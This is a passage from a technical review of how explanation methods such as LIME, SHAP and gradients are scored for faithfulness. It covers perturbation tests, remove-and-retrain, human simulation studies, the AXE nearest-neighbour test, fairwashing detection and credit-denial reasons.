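Their step from this general loss to PGI is also too quick. They describe PGI as the same formula with absolute error in place of squared error, and otherwise interchangeable with LIME. But PGI contains no forecast. It uses the explanation only to choose which features to disturb, and a larger result is better. For small noise, their conclusion holds for a different reason. If $g_j$ is the model's gradient for feature $j$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then

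$$\text{PGI} \approx \sigma \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{j \in S} g_j^2}.$$

This is largest when $S$ contains the features with the largest gradients, so ranking features by gradient size is the best strategy for every $k$.

Agarwal and colleagues' results for logistic regression fit this pattern. The table gives their scores on the home-equity credit data and on a dataset for predicting people's income.

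| Explainer | PGI, credit | PGU, credit | PGI, income | PGU, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.046 | 0.096 | 0.062 | 0.124 |
| SHAP | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.062 | 0.125 |
| Random numbers | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.130 |

SHAP does only a little better than random numbers, as it did against the list of coefficients. A different perturbation would suit it much better. If the test replaced features with their averages and SHAP was explaining the log odds, the log odds would fall by exactly the sum of the replaced features' SHAP values.

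### How much the argument proves

Any score with a best possible value has an explainer that, in principle, reaches it. Even a perfect measure of faithfulness has an optimal explainer, which is one that always describes the model accurately. The prediction-based test that Rawal and colleagues propose as an alternative has one too, since an explainer could search for the features that score highest on it. The existence of an optimal explainer is therefore not evidence against a score.

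Yeh and colleagues had proved similar results for infidelity six years earlier and drew the opposite conclusion. The explanation with the lowest infidelity is the gradient when single features change by tiny amounts, the output of occlusion when features are set to zero one at a time, and the Shapley values when random sets of features, drawn in the right proportions, are set to zero. They took this as support for infidelity, because one formula covered many existing methods. They also used infidelity to design new explainers. For images, they proposed removing square patches, because removing random pixels takes little information from the model when the neighbouring pixels remain.

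The explainer that minimises infidelity gives explanations that depend on the model, unlike the one that does best against a shared reference. It returns $(0.3, 0.1)$ for loan model A and $(0.1, 0.3)$ for B. The same method therefore scores best on every model, even though its descriptions can differ from one model to another.

The argument does show that the choice of neighbourhood can determine in advance which explainer scores best. Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem to this effect. Let $d(f, G)$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model in the class $G$ can achieve on the model $f$. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, G)$. If $f$ is linear, this distance is zero and one explanation can suit every neighbourhood. They conclude that, for other models, it is futile to look for the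 best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

High PGI scores for gradients are thus good evidence that gradients describe the effect of slight noise, but no evidence that a loan applicant or a doctor wants to know about that effect. A test that shares an explainer's assumptions may also miss the explainer's failures. Rawal and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME and SHAP often made PGI and PGU scores misleading as well.

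### Unrealistic inputs

Changing one feature and leaving the rest alone can produce an input that would never occur. Suppose each real applicant's income and savings have the same value in the loan example. Models A and B then give identical outputs for every real applicant. No real applicant has full income and no savings, but the five tests distinguished the models only by their outputs for such applicants.

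Weak noise keeps the copies closer to realistic inputs but may not change the model's output. If a model answers only yes or no, PGI is zero until the noise is strong enough to push some copies across the boundary between the two answers. Rawal and colleagues demonstrate this on artificial data with four clusters. Noise that strong also makes more of the copies unrealistic. Choosing the right strength requires some idea of which features matter, which the explanation was meant to provide.

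Rawal and colleagues ran explainers on four of OpenXAI's datasets and found that random numbers ranked particularly well on PGI and PGU, which they attributed partly to the strength of the noise. But in the figures above from Agarwal and colleagues, random numbers come last on all four measures. The same test can apparently give very different results under different settings.

One way to avoid creating impossible applicants is conditional removal, which averages the model's output over realistic inputs that share the remaining features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes this from interventional removal, which replaces the missing features with reference values regardless of the other features. The two methods give the same answer only when the features are independent. Conditional removal requires a good estimate of how all the features vary together, which is difficult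 when there are many.

It would also hide the difference between the two loan models, because they differ only on inputs that a realistic test leaves out. Among real applicants, someone with an income of 1 always has savings of 1, so removing savings and averaging over realistic applicants leaves the output at 0.9 for both A and B. Removing income gives the same result.

### Removing features and retraining

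Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs can reduce a network's accuracy. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it classified 76.68% of the test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, so the original network's accuracy fell mainly because it had never been trained on images like these.

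Their alternative is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". An explainer ranks the pixels of every training and test image, and the researchers replace the top-ranked share with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A better explainer should make accuracy fall further. They repeated this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks each time.

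Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop were no better than a random choice of pixels, and applying SmoothGrad to them made the results worse. Only two methods, both related to SmoothGrad, clearly beat random choice. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

An artificial dataset shows what retraining achieves. Only four of its 16 features are informative, and the team tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features in that order, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12 useless features and begun removing the informative ones.

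But the retrained network is not the one the explainer described. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that when accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining why a model chose one class over another, treats ROAR more as a measure of how well an explainer finds the dataset's key features.

This is a serious flaw when comparing equally accurate models, because the original model affects ROAR only through the explanations. If two networks have the same architecture and training data and are given the same explanations, their altered images and expected scores will be identical. ROAR therefore violates model relativism, just as a shared reference does.

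Of the two models that classified dogs on grass and cats on carpets, model A used the animals, so an accurate explanation of it marks them. When researchers remove the animals and retrain, the new network can use the backgrounds, so accuracy stays high and the explanation looks worthless. An accurate explanation of model B marks the backgrounds, and it also fails the test because the new network can use the animals. An explanation that marks both would score best, although it is wrong about both models. Hooker and colleagues test several levels of removal, partly because accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. Testing several levels helps to reveal redundancy in the data, but it doesn't show which of the redundant features a given model used.

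The retrained network may also learn from the shape of the removed area, such as the dog-shaped hole Zhou and colleagues warned about. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry explanations in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD.

### Tests that rank explanations in opposite orders

Perturbation tests that keep the model fixed can still contradict one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness with a model of four features. All four are present in the input, and the output is 20. Removing feature 1 alone lowers it by 12, and removing features 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. The outputs for pairs of features are:

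| Features kept | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

They score three explanations, using the top two features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
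| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each test, and any two of the tests rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The explanation $(12, 3, 2, 1)$ gives the exact effect of removing each feature, but keeping only its top two features leaves an output of 1. The rankings differ because the features interact. If each feature had the same effect regardless of the others, the explanation that gave those effects would score best on all three tests.

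To locate such disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues break each test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to combine the assessments into a single score. They describe eight existing tests in these terms, including the five defined above.

| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with a chosen perturbation | Squared error of the explanation's forecast | Average |
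| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | Fall in output | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | The named features alone | Fall in output | Single comparison |
| PGI | Noise on the top features | Size of the change | Average over copies and values of $k$ |
| PGU | Noise on the other features | Size of the change | Average over copies and values of $k$ |

ROAR doesn't fit the scheme, because it alters the model as well as the input.

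On their account, the tests disagree because an explanation can be read as making different claims. A list of two features may mean that the prediction depends on them, which comprehensiveness measures, or that they are enough to produce it, which sufficiency measures. Both claims are about the model, and one can be true while the other is false. Someone has to decide which claim the explanation is meant to make, because more precise measurement can't resolve the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting where the explanation is used can sometimes determine the choice.

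### Reasons for refusing credit

The case study is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit. The notice has to give the "principal reasons" for the decision, and under the official interpretation of the rules, these must accurately describe factors the lender scored. The reasons therefore depend on the lender's model, so two lenders with equally accurate models that rely on different factors may have to give the same applicant different reasons.

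Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the factors a notice names, and the bank later applied for a patent. The method compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among factors such as credit history. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on one perturbation test. The test replaces groups of the applicant's factors with those of the reference profile and measures how closely the improvement in the applicant's score correlates with the share of the notice's factors that each group contains. They then examine two of the choices behind it.

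One is the reference profile, which they argue should be close to the line between approval and refusal, because the notice explains the refusal and is also supposed to show where the application fell short. Comparing the applicant with someone who has excellent credit may reveal shortfalls that didn't affect the decision. One of the official examples supports a reference near that line, since it compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Another compares the applicant with everyone who applied, so the rules allow a reference near the line but don't require one. The bank's method also allows one, although its researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each factor.

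How to treat interactions remains unresolved. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the log odds of default, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Improvement if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
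| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications. Correcting both would improve the log odds by 5.5, but correcting missed payments and high credit use would improve them by 7, so a notice naming that second pair would score higher on comprehensiveness. If the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the first notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

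Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work. If one bad factor is enough to trigger a penalty and the applicant has two, correcting either one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. The same problem arises when a network can recognise a bird by either its beak or its tail and only one is removed. Shapley values would divide the penalty between the two factors. But the rules don't say how to rank factors that act together, and a lender would still have to justify using Shapley values to choose which reasons an applicant sees.

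## Can an explanation be scored by how well it predicts the model's outputs?

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. Researchers can judge an explanation by whether it makes those predictions more accurate, instead of by altering an input and measuring the change in output.

### Tests with people

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used two versions of the test, adapted from proposals by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

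An explanation can reveal the model's output directly. LIME, for example, reports a predicted probability along with its coefficients, so someone could read off the output without understanding the model. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. They also measured each person's accuracy before showing any explanations, and chose inputs so that the model was wrong half the time. People who guessed the true label would then do no better than chance.

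Hase and Bansal recruited 32 students and collected 2,166 predictions about two networks, one for film reviews and one for people's incomes. LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. A method that explains each output with a typical example raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by almost 10 points. No other result was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in the 20 comparisons. The students also rated the explanations, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions.

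Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger study with 1,150 people online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Some participants also saw heat maps from an explainer while studying, but nobody saw explanations during the test. The usefulness of an explainer is

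$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people who did not}}.$$

One network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. People who saw no explanations predicted its outputs correctly 61.6% of the time on average, and those who had studied Grad-CAM's heat maps did so 82.5% of the time, which gives a utility of 1.34. The other two networks classified leaves and two species of fox.

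| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The score compares people's predictions with the network's outputs, not with the true labels or an outline of the animal, so an explainer that highlights the snow behind a husky gets credit if the network uses the snow.

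An explanation with low utility may still be correct. None of the heat maps helped people predict the fox network's outputs. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not what it detects there. Someone who learns that the network uses the ears still doesn't know whether it responds to pointed ears or broad ones. Utility also didn't rise with the explainers' scores on a perturbation test that removes important pixels, and may have fallen slightly. Tests with people measure faithfulness and ease of understanding together, so a single score can't separate the two.

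Some researchers now use a language model to make the predictions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model answered a question and explained its answer, and a second model predicted how the first would answer a related question. The explanations contained useful information for predicting the answers of every model tested. But the result can depend on which model makes the predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that explanations from specially trained models made weak predictors more accurate and strong ones less accurate. These explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the output, and the claims were often wrong.

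### How AXE works

Rawal and colleagues replaced the person with a simple calculation. Their test, AXE, short for "ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation", needs a dataset, the model's yes-or-no output for each data point, and the explanations to be scored. It has two settings, the number of features $n$ and the number of neighbours $k$. For each explanation, it works as follows:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest importance, ignoring signs.
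2. Find the $k$ data points closest to the input on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for those $k$ points, by majority vote.
4. Check whether the prediction matches the model's actual output.

The score for an explainer is the share of correct predictions over all $v$ inputs:

$$\text{AXE} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{i=1}^{v} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = m(x_i)\right],$$

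where $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction from the neighbours and $m(x_i)$ is the model's output. To avoid choosing a single $n$, researchers can repeat the test for every $n$ and take the area under the curve.

AXE satisfies local contextualization because each input has its own neighbours. It satisfies model relativism because the neighbours' outputs come from the model being explained, and on-manifold evaluation because it uses only real data points. The published algorithm doesn't exclude an input from its own neighbours, but it would be better to do so. Otherwise, with $k = 1$, each input would usually be its own nearest neighbour, and almost every explanation would get a perfect score.

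In the terms Shanklin and colleagues use to describe perturbation tests, AXE compares the input with real data points that have similar values for the named features, checks whether the outputs match, and combines the results by majority vote. Like a sufficiency test, it therefore tests whether the named features are enough to determine the output, but it lets the other features vary as they do in the data instead of removing them.

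Rawal and colleagues applied AXE to the four conflicting explanations of one diabetes prediction, using four features and five neighbours. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. These scores match the share of the five neighbours that have the same model output as the explained case, without the final majority vote.

The doctor can't tell from SHAP's high score whether the patient's weight counted towards the diagnosis. SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave body mass index different signs, but AXE ignores signs, so reversing every sign in the SHAP explanation would leave its score at 1.0. Like the six agreement scores, AXE also ignores the sizes of the numbers once it has ranked them, so the explanations $(0.51, 0.49)$ and $(0.99, 0.01)$ of the same prediction always get the same score.

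### The four-cluster example

PGI adds noise to the top features and measures the change in output. Rawal and colleagues use an artificial dataset of 20,000 points to illustrate how it differs from AXE. A quarter of the points lie around each of four centres. The model uses only feature 1 and outputs 1 if that feature is positive.

| Centre of cluster | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
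| Q | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| R | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| S | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| T | 2 | −2 | 1 |

One explanation of the output at Q names feature 1, and another names feature 2. The points closest to Q on feature 1 come from clusters Q and T. Their outputs are all 1, so they predict the output at Q correctly, and the first explanation scores about 1.0. The points closest to Q on feature 2 come from clusters Q and R. About half of their outputs are 1 and half are 0, so the second explanation scores about 0.5.

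The correct explanation scored higher for every $k$ from 1 to 10,000. This range makes sense because the two clusters with positive outputs contain 10,000 points in total, so any larger neighbourhood must include points with the output 0.

PGI is zero for the explanation that names feature 2, however strong the noise, because the model ignores that feature. For feature 1, the output changes only if the noise is below −2. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, this happens with probability $\Phi(-2/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

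| Standard deviation of the noise | Expected PGI, feature 1 | Expected PGI, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00003 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.023 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.159 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.309 | 0 |

At $\sigma = 0.5$, a researcher who makes 1,000 noisy copies will almost certainly get zero for both explanations and be unable to tell which is right. Stronger noise separates them but produces more unrealistic copies.

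The example suits AXE because its two features are unrelated. If the dataset contained only clusters Q and S, the points closest to Q on feature 2 would all have output 1, and the wrong explanation would also score 1.0.

### Detecting fairwashing

Fairwashing means presenting a discriminatory model with explanations that make it look fair. To test whether AXE can detect it, Rawal and colleagues used adversarial models from earlier research. These models based their decisions on race or gender but caused LIME or SHAP to attribute those decisions to a different feature, called a foil.

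The team used three datasets: German Credit, with models that favoured men, and COMPAS and Communities and Crime, with models that favoured white people. Some models had one foil and others had two, making ten cases. In each case, they scored explanations that named the protected feature (race or gender), a foil or some other feature as the most important. A test passed if it scored the protected feature above every foil.

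AXE passed in all ten cases. PGI failed in three, and PGU, which adds noise to the unimportant features, failed in seven.

| Dataset | Cases | AXE, protected feature | AXE, foils | AXE, other features (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2 | 0.990–1.000 | 0.680–0.690 | 0.617–0.622 |
| COMPAS | 4 | 0.956–0.992 | 0.731–0.761 | 0.527–0.534 |
| Communities and Crime | 4 | 0.955–1.000 | 0.755–0.765 | 0.781–0.793 |

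PGU failed some cases narrowly. In one COMPAS case, it gave the protected feature 0.481 and the foil 0.479, where lower is better. PGI, for which higher is better, benefited from a lenient pass mark. In the two COMPAS cases designed to fool LIME, it passed because it gave the protected feature 0.006 and the foils 0.001 or less, even though explanations naming other features averaged about 0.07. If a test also had to rate the protected feature better than the average for other features, PGI would pass in four of the ten cases, PGU in two and AXE still in all ten.

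AXE's perfect record is less impressive because the experiment was easy for this kind of test. Each set of explanations was written by hand and named the same feature for every person. With $n = 1$, AXE therefore measures only how well that feature predicts the model's outputs. Each model's output depended on race or gender alone, so people with the same value of that feature nearly always had the same output, and explanations that named it were almost guaranteed a score close to 1. Correlating each feature with the outputs would probably have found the protected feature too.

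Real explanations name different features for different people, and most models use several features. The experiment doesn't test whether AXE picks out the best explanation under those conditions. The researchers also knew how the models worked, so they knew which explanation was correct. That is a reasonable way to validate a test, but an auditor who receives a single explanation with a score of 0.76 has no obvious way to tell that the score is low without scoring other explanations of the same model.

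No one appears to have independently replicated the experiment or published criticism specifically of AXE. Rawal and colleagues repeated the results in their 2026 paper on Rashomon sets without adding new cases.

### Rare outputs and combinations of features

AXE can give a high score to a useless explanation if the model nearly always produces the same output. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 1,000 loan applicants, all because of low income, but an explanation names shoe size. Most applicants of any shoe size were approved, so predicting from neighbours with similar shoe sizes gives approval for everyone. That is right for 950 applicants, so the explanation scores 0.95. An explanation that names income scores close to 1.0, only about 0.05 higher.

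Using balanced accuracy instead, which averages the accuracy for each output, fixes this. Predictions from the neighbours on shoe size are right for all the approved applicants and none of the refused ones, so the score falls to 0.5. AXE allows this change, although Rawal and colleagues used ordinary accuracy in their experiments. Some of the foils' high scores may therefore reflect uneven outputs. If 70% of a model's outputs are the same, an explanation naming an irrelevant feature can score about 0.7. Uneven outputs are less likely to account for the high scores on COMPAS, where features other than the foils and the protected feature averaged 0.53.

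AXE can also undervalue features that matter only in combination, like the two coins in the earlier example. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two switches is on, and each is equally likely to be on or off. With $n = 1$, an explanation that lists one switch scores 0.5, the same as one that lists an irrelevant feature. With $n = 2$, an explanation that lists both switches scores 1.0.

Averaging over every $n$ helps, but the wrong explanation can still win. Add a light that the model ignores but that happens to match its output 80% of the time. With plenty of data, the scores are:

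| Ranking of features | $n = 1$ | $n = 2$ | $n = 3$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, switch, light | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Light, switch, switch | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.87 |

The explanation that puts the unused light first gets the higher average. When $n$ includes all the features, every ranking scores the same because the neighbours don't depend on the explanation.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem with features that determine which other features matter. Its example is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, in patients with chest pain. If the troponin result is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. Some explainers name the scan or the X-ray but leave out troponin, because their choice between the two already conveys the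 troponin result.

### Explanations designed to score well

An explainer's choice of features can also encode the output. Jethani and colleagues showed this with L2X, which trains one network to select features and another to predict the output from the selection. When L2X could select only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the second network still identified 96% of the digits. A single pixel contains very little information about a digit, but the first network had already classified the digit and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

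Their solution, EVAL-X, scores the selection with a separate predictor, trained on inputs with randomly hidden features. This predictor isn't trained on the explainer's selections, so it can't learn the code. AXE has a similar safeguard, since it compares all data points on the features named for the current input, regardless of which features the explainer named for the others.

The safeguard doesn't stop an explainer from searching for features that happen to give the right answer. Suppose a model's outputs are evenly split, and the data include ten unrelated features that the model ignores. For any input, the neighbours on each irrelevant feature have about a 50% chance of predicting the model's output correctly. The probability that at least one of the ten features gives the right prediction is

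$$1 - 0.5^{10} = 0.999.$$

An explainer that selects whichever feature predicts the model's output for each input would have an AXE score of about 0.999 with $n = 1$, even if it never selected a feature the model uses. This wasn't possible with Rawal and colleagues' hand-written explanations, because each set used the same feature for every input. Requiring one ranking of features for all inputs would prevent it, but the explanations would no longer be about individual predictions.

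*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) used film reviews to show a similar weakness in EVAL-X. The researchers constructed explanations from the model's predicted labels, with no other access to the model. In one method, they chose words by how strongly each was associated with the predicted label. These explanations scored within 10% of what the predictor achieved with the full review, so EVAL-X did not flag them. The model may have used some of the chosen words, but another model that predicted the same labels would get the same explanations even if it relied on different words.

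### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

AXE uses an explanation only to choose features and gets its predictions from the model's outputs for other data points. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, instead use the explanation's numbers to rebuild the model. Each feature $j$ gets a curve $c_j$, which gives the amount by which each value of the feature raises or lowers the output. The rebuilt model adds up the curves:

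$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} c_j(x_j),$$

where $p$ is the number of features and the constant $\alpha_0$ sets the average level. Suppose a loan model's average output is 0.60. If an applicant's income adds 0.12 according to its curve and savings subtract 0.02, the rebuilt model predicts 0.70.

Some explainers produce these curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets a feature to one value for every input in the data, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the changes in output across narrow ranges of the feature. SHAP and LIME explain individual inputs, so for each feature, Selbæk and Hammer sort the inputs into about 20 groups by the feature's value and average its contributions within each group.

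The score compares the rebuilt model $g$ with the original model $f$ on inputs held back from the explainer:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f(x_i) - g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i) - \bar{f})^2},$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average output. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The score can be negative if the reconstruction is worse than that.

Only the constant in the rebuilt model is fitted to the original model's outputs. Selbæk and Hammer chose this design because a flexible predictor can learn things that the explanation doesn't contain. They give an example that resembles AXE with all features included. SHAP values for an input add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output. If someone predicts a new output by averaging these totals over nearby inputs, the individual SHAP values cancel out and leave an average of the model's own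 outputs, so invented SHAP values with the same totals would score just as well.

The study used 13 real and 9 synthetic datasets, with four kinds of model. As a check, the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, which kept the sizes of the effects but assigned them to the wrong feature values. Every explainer's scores on the real datasets then fell below zero.

| Explainer | Original curves | Shuffled curves |
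|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 |

LIME scored low partly because its curves were too flat. When the researchers stretched each curve by a constant to fit the model, LIME's score rose to 0.762, while SHAP's rose less, to 0.823.

The best explainer also depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, adding up the PDP curves gives a reconstruction as accurate as any sum of one-feature curves can be. SHAP did slightly worse than PDP on all five synthetic designs with independent features, but better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features are related.

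This score handles combinations of features worse than AXE does. Suppose two independent features are each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the model outputs their product, $x_1 x_2$. SHAP divides the output equally, giving each feature $x_1 x_2 / 2$. These values are exact and add up to the correct output for every input. But among inputs with $x_1 = 1$, half of feature 1's contributions are 0.5 and half are −0.5, so they average zero. Both curves are flat, and the score is 0. AXE with $n = 2$ would give the same explanation a score of 1.0. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an explanation can't earn a higher score for describing interactions. Curves for pairs of features would help, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and choosing which to include would bring back the fitting they wanted to avoid.

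### Scores that prefer damaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer also tested how often each of six scores ranked an explanation above a damaged version of it. They damaged the explanations by adding increasing amounts of noise to the curves or by shuffling them. Random guessing would be right half the time. The averages below cover three noise levels and shuffling.

| Score | Slight noise | Shuffled | Average |
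|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's score | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 35% | 74% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 29% | 35% |
| Complexity | 34% | 28% | 32% |

Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features with their averages and checks whether the change in output matches their total importance. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Sparseness and complexity measure how concentrated the importance is on a few features.

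Sparseness and complexity scores were usually better for the damaged explanation. Noise tends to exaggerate the importance of a few features, which makes an explanation look simpler. Neither score was designed to measure faithfulness, and this result is a reason not to use them for it.

Infidelity, a metric meant to measure faithfulness, ranked the original above the shuffled version only 35% of the time. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to its dependence on the sizes of the importance numbers, which shuffling leaves largely intact. A mismatch of units may also have contributed. They tested infidelity with slight noise, for which the ideal explanation is the gradient, but they scored SHAP values and other contributions, which are not gradients.

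The researchers' own score did no better than faithfulness correlation, and the small difference was not statistically significant. The test may also have favoured their score, because they damaged the same curves that it uses to rebuild the model. They did not include AXE, which would detect this kind of damage only if it changed the ranking of the features.

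## Can such a test separate models that give the same outputs on the data?

AXE, the nearest-neighbour test, uses a model's outputs on a dataset and no other information about the model. Let $X$ be the dataset, $m(X)$ the list of the model's outputs on it, and $E$ the explanations. Once the numbers of features and neighbours are fixed, the score is a function of these three things:

$$\text{AXE} = A(X,\, m(X),\, E).$$

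If two models give the same output for every data point, $m(X)$ is the same for both, so AXE gives any set of explanations the same score for both. LIME and SHAP may describe the two models differently, because they also run the models on inputs outside the dataset, but AXE can't show which description belongs to which model.

### Two features that are always equal

Suppose a lender records whether each applicant owns a home and whether they have home insurance. Half of the applicants own a home. Every homeowner in the data is insured and nobody else is, so the two features are always equal. Model A approves homeowners and model B approves people with home insurance, so they approve the same applicants.

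If an explanation names home ownership, AXE compares each applicant with others who have the same ownership status. Both models gave all of those people the same output, so AXE's prediction is always right. AXE finds the same neighbours when an explanation names insurance instead, so it makes the same correct predictions.

| Feature named | Score for model A (uses ownership) | Score for model B (uses insurance) |
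|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Home insurance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Something unrelated | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

AXE correctly rejects the unrelated feature, but it gives a perfect score to the wrong explanation of each model. AXE still reveals more than a shared reference, which gives an explanation the same score for every model, even when the models' outputs differ.

Few real features match perfectly. If ownership and insurance match for a share $p$ of applicants, and AXE uses enough neighbours, the feature the model uses scores 1.0 and the other scores about $p$. With 1,000 applicants and a 98% match, the correct explanation scores 0.02 higher, and that difference comes from the 20 applicants for whom the two features don't match.

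### The conflict between two principles

The problem is not specific to AXE. On-manifold evaluation requires an explanation's score to stay the same when a model's outputs change only on unrealistic inputs. Take any score that meets this requirement and uses only the model's outputs, not its code or parameters. Now change model A's outputs for uninsured homeowners and insured non-owners, who never appear in the data, until they match model B's. The score can't change, so for every input $x$ and explanation $e$,

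$$q(x, A, e) = q(x, B, e).$$

The score must therefore favour the same explanation for both models. This conflicts with model relativism as Rawal and colleagues state it in their 2026 paper. In that version, if a model's internal mechanism is different, the score should favour a correspondingly different explanation. No score based only on outputs can satisfy both principles for models like A and B. Rawal and colleagues don't draw this conclusion in either of their papers, but it follows from their definitions.

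The weaker wording in their 2025 paper avoids the conflict. AXE satisfies it because it can favour different explanations for models with different outputs.

Another way to avoid the conflict is to define a model's mechanism as its behaviour on realistic inputs. A and B then have the same mechanism, so there is no difference to reveal. The 2026 paper leans towards this view when it says that models which differ only on unrealistic inputs should have similar explanations. But this definition would not help a bank find out which of its models uses race if the models' outputs were identical.

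In the body of the 2026 paper, Rawal and colleagues claim only that AXE can distinguish models in a Rashomon set "that make different predictions". In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes, but it can't do this for models like A and B.

### Proving that a model uses a protected attribute

Suppose a model approves loans using only an applicant's neighbourhood, which matches race in 96% of cases. An explanation that names race would score about 0.96, although the model has no access to race. Explanations naming race scored about as high in the fairwashing experiment, where the models did use it, so an auditor who saw only that score could not tell whether a model used race. It would help to also score an explanation that names neighbourhood, which would get 1.0, but only if the dataset includes neighbourhood and it doesn't match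 race perfectly.

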